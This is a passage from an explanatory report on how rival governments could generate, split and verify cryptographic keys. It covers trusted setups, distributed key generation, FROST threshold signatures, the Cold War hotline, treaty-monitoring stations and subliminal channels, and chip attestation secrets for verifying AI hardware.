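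A simple check of the published verification keys would have revealed the problem. Foom had offered a bug bounty since June 2025, but the omission remained for about eight months. zkSecurity admits that it could have missed such a problem in its own audits, because clients often ask auditors to review the code but not the deployed version. The firm now plans to insist on seeing both. A scan of other blockchain applications found the same fault in a few, none of which held much money.

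Even when developers complete both phases, somebody has to check the result. The designers of Powers of Tau expected the coordinator and anyone else interested to do this, and estimated that checking a single update to a large string would take 55 minutes. *Trust, But Verify When Using the Powers of Tau* (Baghery, 2025) argues that this is not enough and describes attacks that become possible unless every user or every participant checks the final parameters. It also offers a faster method of checking, which makes that demand more reasonable. Two governments could each run the checks, but they would have to run them on the parameters that the finished system uses.

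### What would count as evidence of success?

Because forged proofs look genuine, the absence of known forgeries is weak evidence that a trapdoor is safe. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that a trapdoor leaked and, if it did, a 20% chance that a forger would have attracted attention by now. Learning that nobody has found a forgery should lower their estimate of a leak to about 0.8%.

The evidence is stronger where a thief would be tempted to act quickly. Todd pointed out that someone who stole the DNSSEC root key would struggle to make money from it, whereas someone with the Zcash trapdoor could counterfeit coins. A greedy forger might well have created enough coins to be noticed. A government that could forge reports under an arms control agreement would probably be more patient, since it might need only one false report and would have good reason to save the trapdoor for that.

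Filming the participants doesn't prove that they destroyed their secrets. Wilcox conceded that all six people in the 2016 ceremony could have staged it like a magic trick and kept copies.

Transcripts and audits can still rule out many other kinds of cheating. Anybody can download the 242-megabyte KZG transcript and confirm that each update built on the one before, that no contributor erased the earlier secrets, and that the final string has the right form. The Zcash participants' messages formed a chain of hashes, which the company posted on Twitter and recorded in the Bitcoin blockchain so that nobody could quietly rewrite them later. When the company withdrew the transcript, people could compare the rebuilt version with the hashes from 2016.

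Two firms audited the KZG ceremony before or around the time it opened to the public. One examined the specification and its implementation, and the other examined the coordinating server. According to Wang and colleagues, NCC Group audited the code for the 2016 Zcash ceremony. That audit partly answers Todd's complaint, but reviewing source code doesn't show that the discs contained a program built from it. An independent party would have to rebuild the program and compare it with the one on the discs.

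Such checks narrow the risk to two possibilities. Either every contributor to one of the phases kept or leaked their secret, or the auditors overlooked a fault in the mathematics or the software. A government could guard against the first by contributing with its own equipment and code, and against the second by hiring its own cryptographers.

But outsiders can make these checks only if the records survive. Wang and colleagues found that many projects had failed to keep the intermediate results of their setups, and that some had lost even the final ones. They could no longer find the full transcript of DeGate's ceremony, in which only five people protected the trapdoor from attackers.

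## Can a key that stays in use be generated so that no one ever holds it?

Yes, several parties can create a signing key and use it for years while each holds only a share, so that no person or device ever has the whole key. The DNSSEC ceremonies lack this protection, since every HSM contains the complete KSK. Parties to a shared key need their shares for every signature, so they can't delete them as the participants in a trusted setup delete their secrets. If the key is set up so that one honest party can prevent misuse, every signature requires all the shares, and any party that loses its share or refuses to use it makes the key useless.

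### Splitting a key that already exists

IANA protects the backups of the KSK with secret sharing, in which an HSM makes a key and splits it into seven pieces. The arithmetic is easier with three holders, any two of whom can recover the key. Suppose the key is 4 and all calculations use remainders after division by 11. The device picks a random slope, say 8, and gives each holder one value of the line

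f(z) = 4 + 8z

A receives f(1) = 12, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. B receives f(2) = 20, which leaves 9, and C receives f(3) = 28, which leaves 6. The key is f(0), which nobody receives.

Any two holders can recover the key by extending the line back to zero, though a single value still reveals nothing about it. A and B use the formula f(0) = 2f(1) − f(2), which gives 2 × 1 − 9 = −7, or 4 modulo 11. The other pairs use different weights. B and C calculate 3 × 9 − 2 × 6 = 15, which is also 4 modulo 11. A and C calculate (3 × 1 − 6) ÷ 2, and since −3 is 8 modulo 11, they get 4 too.

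The device that splits a key is the weak point, because it holds the whole key first and its owner could keep a copy. NIST (2025) defines a threshold scheme as one whose private key "is or becomes" shared among several parties, which includes keys that were once whole. A government that didn't trust the device's owner would want a key generated in pieces from the start.

### Creating the key in pieces

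Distributed key generation does without the device by exploiting the fact that shares can be added. If A, B and C each split a secret of their own among all three, and each party adds up the pieces it receives, the totals are shares of the sum of the three secrets. For a 2-of-3 key, the protocol works like this:

1. Each party picks a random polynomial, in this case a line. A picks 3 + 2z, B picks 5 + z and C picks 7 + 5z.
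2. Each commits to its coefficients by publishing powers of 2 modulo 23, the group from the trusted-setup example. A publishes 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 and 2<sup>2</sup> = 4, B publishes 9 and 2, and C publishes 13 and 9.
3. Each privately sends the others one value of its line, at z = 1 for A, z = 2 for B and z = 3 for C. It keeps its own value.
4. Each checks the values it has received against the senders' commitments.
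5. Each adds up its three values to obtain its share.

| | From A's line | From B's line | From C's line | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (z = 1) | 5 | 6 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| B (z = 2) | 7 | 7 | 6 | 20 | 9 |
| C (z = 3) | 9 | 8 | 0 | 17 | 6 |

The three lines add up to 15 + 8z, or 4 + 8z modulo 11. This is the same line as before, with the same shares, but nobody chose the 4 or the 8. Any two parties could pool their shares to find the key, but in a real protocol they never do.

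To check the 7 that A sent, B calculates 2<sup>7</sup>, which leaves 13. B then multiplies A's first commitment by the square of the second, 8 × 4<sup>2</sup> = 128, which also leaves 13. If A had sent 8 instead, B would have got 3 and complained. A would then have to publish the correct value for B. Publishing it gives conspirators nothing new, because either A sent a wrong value or B made a false complaint, and the cheater already knew the correct one.

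Multiplying everyone's first commitments gives the public key. Here, 8 × 9 × 13 leaves a remainder of 16, which is 2<sup>4</sup>, so the parties have the public key for the private key 4 without having calculated 4. In a group of realistic size, nobody could work backwards from the public key to the private key.

Outsiders can repeat this multiplication, but they can't check the private values, so they have to rely on the recipients to complain. By contrast, anyone can check a whole powers-of-tau string. A government that takes part can at least check everything that goes into its own share.

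The method suits elliptic-curve keys, whose private half is a single random number. The KSK is an RSA key, so the parties generating it together would have to compute the product of two primes that none of them knew. Protocols for this exist but take much more work.

Even the simpler protocols are easy to get wrong. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira (2024) reviewed how election systems create keys for the trustees who jointly decrypt votes. They found that one of the few publications to define a full threshold protocol for elections described an insecure one. They also supplied a security proof for Belenios, a voting system that cites this publication as its basis but doesn't have the flaw.

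### Steering the key

When parties publish their public values in turn, the last one may be able to choose the joint key. Suppose two governments want a key that requires both of them, and plan to multiply their public values modulo 23. The first has the secret 3 and publishes 2³ = 8. The second waits for this number, then chooses 1 as the joint secret key, which has the public key 2¹ = 2. It publishes 6, because 8 × 6 = 48, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 23.

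The second government now knows the joint key and can sign alone. In a realistic group, it wouldn't know the secret behind its own 6, but it could choose its other commitment to fit the one value it has to send, so the first government's check would still succeed. To prevent this, the governments can exchange sealed commitments before revealing their public values, or each can prove that it knows the secret behind its value, as contributors to a trusted setup do.

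A party can still influence the key by dropping out. In the 2-of-3 example, C might follow the protocol until it has seen the public values and then decide whether to send faulty shares. The public key is 16 if C cooperates, but if the others exclude it, the private key becomes 3 + 5 = 8 and the public key is 3. A party in C's position that wants an even public key gets one three times out of four on average, the same advantage as in a coin toss with one walkout. Each additional conspirator doubles the number of keys to choose from.

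This is a minor problem for an ordinary signing key. A choice between two keys would at most double the chance of getting a weak one, and ten conspirators could increase it about a thousandfold, but if the chance started at one in 2<sup>128</sup>, it would still be negligible. The interruption itself is a bigger problem when every party must hold a share, because the others can't exclude the culprit and carry on.

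### Signing without assembling the key

Threshold signing is easiest to explain with Schnorr signatures. A signer with the private key x picks a one-time random number k and calculates R = 2<sup>k</sup>. The signer hashes R, the public key and the message to get a challenge c, then calculates s = k + cx. The signature is the pair R and s. A verifier checks that 2<sup>s</sup> equals R multiplied by the public key to the power c.

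Since s is a sum, several people can each calculate part of it. Suppose A and B, with the shares 1 and 9, want to sign a message. A picks the random number 4 and publishes 16, while B picks 9 and publishes 6. The product leaves R = 4. If the challenge is 3, each multiplies it by their share and by the weight from the recovery formula, which is 2 for A and −1 for B, and then adds their random number:

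- A calculates 4 + 3 × 2 × 1 = 10.
- B calculates 9 + 3 × (−1) × 9 = −18, which leaves 4.

Together these make 14, which leaves s = 3. The verifier finds that 2<sup>3</sup> is 8 and that 4 × 16<sup>3</sup> also leaves 8, so the signature is valid. The random numbers hide both shares, and nobody has calculated the key.

*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, a 2024 specification by Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, turns this idea into a practical protocol. In the first round, the signers exchange commitments to their random numbers, and in the second they send their parts of the signature. Each signer uses two random numbers and combines them with a hash of the message and everyone's commitments. Otherwise, a dishonest signer could run many sessions at once and combine the answers into a signature that nobody had approved.

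The random numbers must also be new each time. Many ordinary signing programs derive them from the message and the private key, which protects against a bad random number generator. *Two-Round Threshold Schnorr Signatures with FROST* (Goldberg and Wood, 2022, an earlier draft) explains that FROST avoids this method because it would let a single malicious participant recover the key.

In the small example, A asks B to sign the same message again but changes its own random number, so the challenge changes, say from 3 to 5. If B reuses its random number, 9, its answer is 9 − 5 × 9 = −36, which is 8 modulo 11. The answer has risen by 4 while the challenge has risen by 2, so B's share must be −2, which is 9 modulo 11. A now has two shares and therefore the key. A FROST signer therefore needs good randomness for every signature, unlike a contributor to a trusted setup, who needs it once.

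A FROST signature looks like any other Schnorr signature, so existing software can verify it, but it doesn't reveal that several parties were involved or which of them signed. If a participant sends a faulty signature share, the attempt fails, but the others can identify that participant and try again with a different group. The specification doesn't cover distributed key generation, so rival governments would have to agree on a separate protocol for creating the key.

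There is little official guidance on how to do this. The FROST specification is informational, not an internet standard. NIST lists no standard among its publications on threshold cryptography, and its notes on threshold Schnorr signatures have been a draft since 2022. In January 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited cryptographers to submit schemes. Each submission needs a specification, an open-source implementation, a report on experiments and notes on patents.

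Teams must first present a preview. *Threshold Call, Previews, Workshop* (2026), a notice on NIST's discussion forum, reported 26 written previews from 23 teams for the first round. NIST scheduled 24 talks for the third round, between 30 September and 13 October 2026. The aim is to collect reference material, so a government that insists on standardised methods may have to wait a long time.

Quantum computers threaten Schnorr keys just as they threaten powers-of-tau strings. NIST has standardised a replacement signature called ML-DSA, but its private key is harder to split into shares because it consists of small numbers, whereas ordinary secret sharing produces shares of any size. In *We are speaking at MPTS 2026*, the cryptography company PQShield announced one of the previews, which offers a threshold version of ML-DSA that uses short shares.

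### Keeping the shares safe

A share must stay secret for as long as the key is in service, which gives thieves plenty of time. If they have a 2% chance per year of stealing each of two shares, they have about a 3.3% chance of holding both after ten years.

The parties can reduce this risk by refreshing their shares. They run the protocol again with lines that are zero at z = 0 and add the results to their existing shares. If the new lines add up to 4z, the joint line changes from 4 + 8z to 4 + 12z, or 4 + z, and the shares change from 1, 9 and 6 to 5, 6 and 7. The key is still 4, so its public half stays the same. A thief with A's old share and B's new one would calculate 2 × 1 − 6 = −4, or 7, instead of 4. If the parties refresh every year, a thief has to steal both shares in the same year, and the ten-year risk falls to about 0.4%.

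Refreshing the shares works only if the parties delete their old ones, and nobody can check that they have. A similar procedure can add or remove members without changing the public key. But if enough former members kept their shares from the same period, they could still rebuild the key.

### The price of protection against misuse

If any *t* of *n* parties can use a key together, *t* colluding parties can misuse it, and *n* − *t* + 1 must refuse in order to block them. One honest party can therefore prevent misuse only if *t* = *n*, but then a single refusal or lost share also prevents legitimate use.

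A better protocol can't remove this trade-off. If a group can produce a legitimate signature without an objector, it can also produce an illegitimate one, because the arithmetic is the same.

The table compares four arrangements. The last two columns assume that each party has a 5% chance of being dishonest and a 5% chance of losing its share, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Colluders needed for misuse | Refusals or losses that block use | Chance that enough parties are dishonest | Chance that too many shares are lost |
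|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | 2 | 1 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 2-of-3 with a neutral party | 2 | 2 | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 3-of-7 | 3 | 5 | 0.38% | 0.0006% |

Three of seven is also the number of crypto officers who activate a DNSSEC HSM, although that device holds the complete key.

By these figures, 3-of-5 is safer than 2-of-3 in both respects. But rival governments can't assume that each party has the same small chance of being dishonest. In a 2-of-3 arrangement, a government that wants to cheat needs only the neutral party, which it could bribe, threaten or hack. Its rival would have to trust the neutral party about as much as it would have to trust a sole keyholder.

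Adding shares doesn't help if the same parties hold them. If each rival has two shares of a 3-of-5 key and the neutral party has one, either rival can still sign with only the neutral party's help. Giving one share to each of five countries is safer, because a cheating rival then has to win over two of the three neutral countries. But the other rival still can't prevent misuse just by refusing to cooperate.

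Lost shares are easier to deal with than refusals to sign. A government can keep backups of its own share or split it among its own officials. If two governments share a 2-of-2 key and each splits its share among five officials, any three of whom can recover it, the chance of losing the key falls from 9.75% to about 0.23%, and misuse still requires both governments. None of this helps if one government refuses to sign.

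### An election that nobody could count

In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) lost access to the results of its leadership election, which it had run on the Helios voting system with encrypted ballots. As heise online's *WTF* explains, each of three trustees generated a key pair, and decryption required all three private keys. This 3-of-3 arrangement protected voters from collusion between any two trustees.

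Voting closed on 16 November. Two trustees then supplied their parts of the decryption, but the third, Moti Yung, had lost his private key. Turner reports in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* that the IACR cancelled the election and scheduled a new one for 21 November to 20 December, with the same candidates and electoral roll. It also lowered the decryption threshold to two of three trustees and promised them clearer written procedures. The lower threshold would let any two trustees decrypt individual votes, which the original design was meant to prevent.

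Yung resigned as a trustee, and Michel Abdalla replaced him. IACR (2025) had listed Abdalla as its sitting president and his post as one of the seven up for election. The association has thousands of members but chose a replacement from its own leadership, which suggests that independent and qualified trustees may be hard to find at short notice.

The year before, Benaloh and colleagues had written that trustees rarely understand their responsibilities clearly. Such a mistake by professional cryptographers supports this point and suggests that government officials would need regular practice with their shares. IANA sets a sensible precedent by checking every year that the holders of its recovery key shares still have them.

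The IACR described the loss as an honest mistake. If a rival government announced that it had lost its share, the others couldn't tell whether that was true or it was refusing to sign. The consequences could also be worse, because the IACR needed only a month to repeat its vote, while IANA gave resolver operators 21 months to prepare for a new root key.

### A joint key in everyday use

The League of Entropy, a group of companies, universities and other organisations, runs drand, a service that publishes random numbers at regular intervals. People can use these numbers to draw lottery winners, for example, without having to trust whoever runs the lottery. The League's five founders include institutions in Switzerland, Chile and the United States. They and other members held a key generation ceremony on 21 July 2020, according to Protocol Labs' *Announcing the League of Entropy Mainnet Upgrade*.

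*Celebrating Six Years of Post-Quantum Security*, by QRL, a blockchain foundation that joined later, outlines the procedure. Each member's computer first creates its own long-term key pair. All the public keys go into a group file, and the computers then use distributed key generation to create the collective key.

For each random number, the members jointly sign a message and derive the number from the signature. They use BLS signatures, which contain no random part, so only one valid signature exists for each message and the signers can't choose the result. Cloudflare, one of the founders, explains that anyone can check the output against the collective public key.

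If enough members colluded to meet the threshold, they could secretly calculate future numbers. These would match the numbers the League later published, so nobody could detect the collusion from the output. By drand's count, the League has 16 member organisations. If the threshold were nine, for instance, any nine members could misuse the key and any eight could block its use.

Aragon ZK Research's *How to Build a Time Lock Crypto Service* describes how to encrypt a message so that it becomes readable only when the League publishes its signature for a chosen time. Colluding members could also read such messages early.

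The service shows that organisations in different countries can create and use a joint key. It is weaker evidence that hostile governments could, because the League's members want the service to work and have little to gain from blocking it. They also use the same open-source software, so a single flaw could expose many shares at once. In one reported failure, drand's test network stopped producing random numbers before the ceremony for the second version of the software.

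### Several keys and a rule

The parties can avoid creating a joint key. Each makes an ordinary key pair on its own equipment, and verifiers accept a statement only if enough of the parties have signed it. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, protects its root this way. Five people hold separate keys, and three must sign. A file lists their public keys and this threshold. A new version of the file is valid only if enough of the old keyholders and enough of the new ones sign it.

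This method is easier to check because it has no shares that someone could miscalculate and no joint key whose value someone could bias. A government can test its own key on its own, choose its own HSM supplier and replace the key if the supplier stops supporting the device. It can also use ML-DSA now, without waiting for a threshold version. Each signature belongs to a known key, so the signatures on a false statement show whose keys approved it, though a keyholder could still claim that theirs had been stolen.

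Each government could also set its own rule for which signatures its verifiers require, as in the Internet Governance Project's 2007 plan for the DNS root. If two rivals each required their own signature plus any two others, nobody could deceive either government's verifiers without that government's key, and neither could stop the other from accepting statements that the remaining parties had signed. But if both governments have to accept the same statement, both must sign it, so each has a veto again.

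The drawback is that every verifier has to know the rule and apply it correctly. DNSSEC resolvers that have several trust anchors for the root normally accept a signature from any one of them. Giving them a second government's key without changing the software would therefore make forgery easier, because a thief would need to steal only one of the two keys. Extra signatures also take up space. Three ML-DSA signatures need more than seven kilobytes even at the lowest security level.

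A joint key is therefore most useful where verifiers can handle only one ordinary signature and are hard to change. It is also the natural choice for a service like drand, which needs a single result that no signer can influence.

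## How have rival governments shared keys or verification secrets before?

There is no well-documented case of rival governments generating a key together. The League of Entropy's members did so, but they were partners in a service they all wanted. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange keys that each would make alone. American researchers later worked out how two hostile states could both trust one monitoring station, but their strongest scheme seems to have remained a proposal.

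### The hotline's paper tapes

In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to connect Washington and Moscow by teleprinter. The White House (1963) described the link as a first step towards reducing the risk of war by accident or miscalculation. The messages needed encryption, and presumably neither government wanted to show the other how its ciphers worked.

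They settled on one-time tapes. A teleprinter character is five bits, each a punched or blank position in a row on a paper tape. The cipher machine XORs each character with the next row of a random key tape. If the character is 10110 and the key row is 01101, the machine sends 11011. The receiver's machine XORs this with 01101 from an identical key tape and gets 10110 back. If the key tape is truly random and nobody reuses it, an eavesdropper can't recover the text with any amount of computing power.

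All the secrecy lay in the tape, so the machine contained no secrets. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2024), a Norwegian company made the machines for both ends. Under the two governments' *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), the United States sold the Soviet Union four sets, with spare parts, test equipment and technical literature. Soviet engineers could examine them for unwanted additions without learning anything about the ciphers that protected other American traffic.

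The memorandum made each government responsible for the tapes that encrypted its own messages. Crypto Museum reports that the Russians insisted on producing their own keys. Special couriers took the tapes to the sender's embassy in the other capital, and the embassy delivered them to the terminal there. (The memorandum's sentence about delivery appears to swap the two terminals, since the receiver is the one who needs the tape.) Each roll had a stamp on its side that would be distorted if anyone unrolled the paper to copy it, because they couldn't wind it back with exactly the same tension.

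This division limited the damage from either side's mistakes. If the Soviet tapes had been predictable, eavesdroppers could have read Moscow's messages but not Washington's. The rule also outlasted the original equipment. The *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America* and the Soviet Union on improving the link kept the one-time tapes and the 1963 arrangements for supplying them.

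However, the tapes couldn't prove who had written a message. Both governments held a copy of each tape, so either could have forged a message and claimed the other had sent it. Encryption alone didn't prevent alteration either. An outsider who correctly guessed that a character was 10110 could flip the third bit in transit, changing the encrypted 11011 to 11111, and the receiver would decrypt it as 10010. Two leaders who only wanted to talk privately could accept the first weakness and watch for the second, but a government that wants evidence against its rival needs something closer to a signature.

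### A station on the rival's soil

To check a ban on nuclear tests, one country, the monitor, might place seismometers in the territory of another, the host. The readings would then come from a place controlled by the government with the most reason to falsify them. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, worked on this problem for years. A solution had to meet three requirements:

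- The host can read everything the station sends, so that the monitor can't use it for spying.
- The monitor can tell that the readings are genuine.
- Neither can forge readings and blame the other.

In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985), Simmons compares two basic designs. In the first, the station and the monitor share a secret key. The station might add 16 zeros to a 48-bit reading and encrypt all 64 bits. If the host forges a message without knowing the key, there is only a 1 in 65,536 chance that it will decrypt to something ending in 16 zeros. After each exchange, the monitor gives the host the key for that message so the host can check what the message contained.

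The host therefore has to let the message out before reading it, which could be an unacceptable risk if the message is long. If the host had the key earlier, it could forge readings, because the same key encrypts and decrypts messages.

The second design uses a pair of keys. The host receives the decryption key in advance and reads each message before forwarding it, but can't derive the encryption key and so can't forge messages. This meets the first two requirements. The third depends on who holds the encryption key, because a monitor that knew it could forge data showing an explosion.

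*Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, describes a seismometer package that would sign its own readings. The designers chose RSA signatures, partly because there was no third party that both sides trusted and partly because a station would send about 100 million bits a day. But a government could still disown a signed reading by saying that the official who generated the key had defected, so the package had to generate its own key after both sides had sealed it. Its steel tube would sit in a borehole filled with concrete, where the seismometers would probably detect any attempt to dig it up.

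With this design, nobody ever needs to know the private key, but both governments depend on a single device to generate it, as users of the DNSSEC root do. Whichever side built the device, the other would suspect hidden functions. In several proposals, one side would build a batch of devices and the other would dismantle a sample. If the builder rigged one device out of ten and the inspectors dismantled nine at random, the rigged one would still end up in the ground one time in ten. The inspectors could also dismantle a rigged device and fail to recognise the tampering.

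Simmons's *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988) removes this dependence on one key by chaining two or more private authentication channels. Each participant contributes one channel and needs to trust only that one. Nobody has to keep any of the data secret from anyone else, and an undetectable forgery would require all the parties to cooperate. An outside arbiter can also be sure that the data are authentic.

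A party could presumably still stop the data by withdrawing its part, but this veto matters less than it would for a signing key that the whole internet needs. If a station stops transmitting, the monitor knows that something is wrong, even if the host blames a power cut.

Simmons called this a complete technical solution after nearly two decades of development, but it is complete only if the instrument measures the ground correctly, which he assumed at the outset. If the host muffled the sensor, the record would still pass authentication, but the vibrations in it would be wrong. There is also little evidence that rival governments put the scheme into practice. Anderson discusses the sealed devices as a design and the sampling procedures as proposals, and neither his account nor Simmons's shows that the Soviet Union consented.

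### The missile count and the hidden channel

Simmons also found a way to cheat in such systems. In *The history of subliminal channels* (1998), he traces the discovery to a 1978 plan for counting American missiles, rather than to the seismic stations. The United States would move 100 Minuteman missiles among 1,000 silos, using trucks that looked the same loaded or empty. The Soviet Union would have to destroy all 1,000 silos to be sure of hitting every missile. To show that there were no more than 100, a sealed unit in each silo would send a signed report of whether the silo held a missile. Soviet officials had to be able to verify the signatures, without Americans being able to forge them.

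Klaus Schmeh, writing for ScienceBlogs (2018), says the plan called for a cryptographic module built by the Soviets. Experts had already approved the protocol when it reached Sandia, which was supposed to help only with the hardware. Simmons noticed that a Soviet module could hide extra information in its signatures. Ten bits, which have 1,024 possible values, would be enough to identify a silo and reveal where the missiles were.

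The simplest version needs two encryption keys that both match the same decryption key. The host decrypts a message and finds exactly the agreed text. The receiver re-encrypts the text with each key to see which one the sender used, and learns one extra bit. Simmons called this a subliminal channel, because the host can't detect it without breaking the underlying cipher.

Signatures that contain a random number offer much more room for hidden messages. In Anderson's example, a signer tries random numbers until ten agreed bits of the signature match the hidden message, which takes about a thousand attempts. A receiver who also knows the private key can recover the entire random number, which could itself be a message. In the small Schnorr example, the private key was 4, the challenge c was 3 and the signature's second part s was also 3. The receiver calculates 3 − 3 × 4 = −9, which is 2 modulo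 11, so the signer's random number was 2. Simmons showed in 1985 that a similar signature scheme could carry as much hidden text as open text. By 1998 a signature could conceal a couple of hundred bits.

The United States never used the counting plan. Schmeh reports that Simmons attributed this to cost rather than the hidden channel, which the National Security Agency agreed was possible in theory but thought easy to prevent. The history relies heavily on what Simmons remembered some 20 years later, when he could no longer follow some of his original notes. One of Schmeh's readers suspected that Simmons had confused the Minuteman with another missile, the MX. These doubts don't affect the mathematics, but they make the story weak evidence of what the two governments were prepared to accept. Anderson says that a later missile treaty relied on sampling, in which the Russians could choose 20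 silos and have the Americans uncover them for satellites to see.

Anderson's remedy for the hidden channel is a signature scheme such as RSA, in which the signer has no random numbers to choose. *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988) instead proposes having the host help choose the random numbers. The sender commits to one number, the host replies with another, and the sender must use their product. The host checks this before forwarding the message. If the host chose its number at random, the sender can't have controlled the product. Taking part doesn't let the host forge a signature.

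This is the commitment method from coin tossing, applied to a treaty between hostile states. Desmedt admitted that a sender could still signal one bit by forcing the host to halt the exchange, although the host would notice. A sender could also hide a little information in its public key, but only once, because the key doesn't change. He considered his signature system less practical than a related method that authenticates messages through live questions and answers. Both methods apply only to digital messages, so the host would need other measures to stop a station from signalling through small variations in timing.

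The same problem could arise if a government let its rival's chips sign reports inside its own data centres. It would have to make sure the signatures didn't leak data it was trying to protect.

### How test-ban stations sign their data today

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force, but its preparatory organisation, the CTBTO, already runs a worldwide monitoring network. Sandia's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended public-key signatures for monitoring by many countries and advised using them at all critical stations. The alternative is a code based on a shared secret key, which both creates and verifies the code, as Mukhortova explains in a CTBTO conference poster. If every member state held that key, any of them could forge the data it was supposed to check.

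The recommendation took some time to put into practice. Herrington, Rembold and colleagues wrote in *Certification of U.S. International Monitoring System Stations* that correct authentication had been "problematic", partly because station operators and manufacturers lacked detailed specifications. Their tests of American equipment covered signatures, physical security, intrusion monitoring and changing keys remotely.

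Today each station has its own key. CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations* announced an April 2026 course for the people responsible for a station's keys. Member states nominate the participants, who learn to generate a key pair, request a certificate for the public key and install the certificate on the station's equipment.

This is less demanding than what Simmons had in mind. One of the certified stations is 45 kilometres north-west of Tehran, according to CTBTO's *Six more IMS stations certified*. A valid signature shows that nobody altered the data on the way to Vienna. It is much weaker evidence that the host didn't tamper with the data, because the host's own people may have generated the key and the host has physical access to the ground around the sensor.

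The network can tolerate this because a large underground explosion also shakes stations in neighbouring countries. *Putting the CTBT into practice* describes how seismic stations on land can also pick up signals from the sea where underwater coverage is thin. A host would therefore have to falsify its readings so that they matched those from other stations. A computation in a data centre leaves no comparable trace abroad, so a verifier of AI hardware would have to rely more on the signature.

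### Passports and internet routes

Governments can verify each other's electronic passports without a common root key. The chip in a passport holds the owner's details and a digital signature on them. Each issuing state has its own root key, which certifies the keys that sign its passports. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, runs a directory through which states exchange certificates and lists of revoked ones. States can also exchange root certificates directly through diplomatic channels.

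ICAO's directory distributes the certificates used to verify passports, but each state decides which foreign roots to accept. A border computer should use the French root only for French passports, so someone who stole the French root key could forge French passports but not German ones. Hostile governments can still verify each other's passports without holding a share in each other's keys.

Internet routing has five trust anchors instead of a single root, with one for each regional address registry, including APNIC. Networks tell each other which addresses they can reach, and a false announcement can divert traffic. The holder of a block of addresses can therefore sign a statement naming the network allowed to announce it, backed by certificates that trace back to a trust anchor. The registries are membership organisations rather than governments, so they are at best an indirect precedent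 for rival states.

The five regional internet registries each have their own root certificate, but more roots don't necessarily mean more protection. Verifying software normally trusts all five, and each certificate covers every internet address, not just those in its registry's region. This avoids disruption when addresses move between regions, but it also lets any one registry, acting alone, certify a false holder for addresses on another continent. A false certificate might be discovered quickly if it appeared in a public repository, but it could already have done some damage by then.

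### Separate secrets and joint ones

| Arrangement | Who makes the secrets | Who could forge | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | The sender makes each tape and gives the receiver a copy | Either government | Used from 1963 |
| Sealed seismic package | The package, after both sides seal it | Nobody, if the device is sound | Designed |
| Simmons's chain of channels | Each party makes its own | Only all the parties together | Proposed |
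| Test-ban stations | Each station's operator | Anyone who obtains the station's key | In use |
| Passports | Each state | Each state, for its own passports | In use |
| Internet routing | Each regional registry | Any registry, for any address | In use |

In every arrangement that went into service, the parties made their secrets separately. Even the stronger proposals among states did not involve distributed key generation. The sealed package would have given two rivals a single signing key, but they would only have watched a device create it. Desmedt's protocol comes closest to joint generation, but it generates a random number for one signature rather than a lasting key.

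Separate keys suit passports and the hotline because each signer is the proper authority for what it signs, as France is for French passports and the White House is for the president's messages to Moscow. A report about AI hardware is more like a reading from a seismic station, because the government that controls the site may want the report to be false. Simmons's chain suits that situation and works much like a rule requiring several signatures. But Simmons's chain and the 2008 proposal to split the KSK are precedents only as designs, and there is no record of rival governments having trusted either one.

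## Does the one-honest-participant guarantee carry over to a chip's root secrets?

The guarantee carries over to two of the three root secrets behind a chip's attestation, but not to the one inside the chip. Rival governments could split the key that certifies genuine chips and the key that signs their firmware, so that one honest government could prevent anyone from misusing either. They could also add their own random numbers to the device secret, the value from which a chip derives its identity. But the chip would then hold the whole secret, and the governments would have to trust the chip's maker that it doesn't leak. Even if the certificate key is split, a cheat can trick honest signers into certifying a piece of software as a chip, a weakness that a trusted setup doesn't have.

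### From a fused number to a signed report

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chipmakers can build into data-centre processors. Its host, the industry body CHIPS Alliance (2025), names Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and AMD as partners. The 2.1 hardware design was released in October 2025. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the matching specification, is still a draft and describes how a random number in the chip leads to a signed report.

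The number is a seed in the chip's fuses, tiny switches that the factory can set once and nobody can reset. When the chip powers on:

1. The hardware reads the seed, which the fuses hold in encrypted form, and decrypts it with a key built into the circuits. The result is the device secret.
2. The chip derives a permanent identity key pair from the device secret, then clears the secret from its registers.
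3. It derives a local identity key, which also depends on any random numbers that the chip's owner has added. The permanent key signs a certificate for the local one.
4. It hashes the first piece of replaceable firmware and mixes the hash into the next key, so altered firmware would produce a different key. The local key signs a certificate that records the hash.
5. That firmware does the same for the main firmware, whose key signs for whatever the chip runs next.

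A verifier follows these certificates upwards from the report. The chain inside the chip ends at the permanent key, whose factory-issued certificate is signed with the maker's certificate key. Code in read-only memory also checks the signature on any firmware before running that firmware, so whoever controls the firmware signing key decides which firmware the chip accepts.

| Secret | Where it comes from | How many exist | What a thief could do with it |
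|---|---|---|---|
| Device secret | The chip or the factory | One for each chip | Sign false reports in that chip's name |
| Maker's certificate key | The maker's HSM | A few for each maker | Certify any number of imaginary chips |
| Firmware signing key | The maker | A few for each chip design | Run other firmware on genuine chips |

### What Intel keeps

Intel's SGX, which runs sensitive code in protected areas called enclaves, relies on two root secrets in each processor. According to *SinClave* (2023), Intel generates the provisioning secret at a special facility, and its provisioning service keeps a copy to identify the processor later. The processor itself generates the other secret, the seal key, which encrypts data that an enclave stores outside the enclave. Intel doesn't know the seal key.

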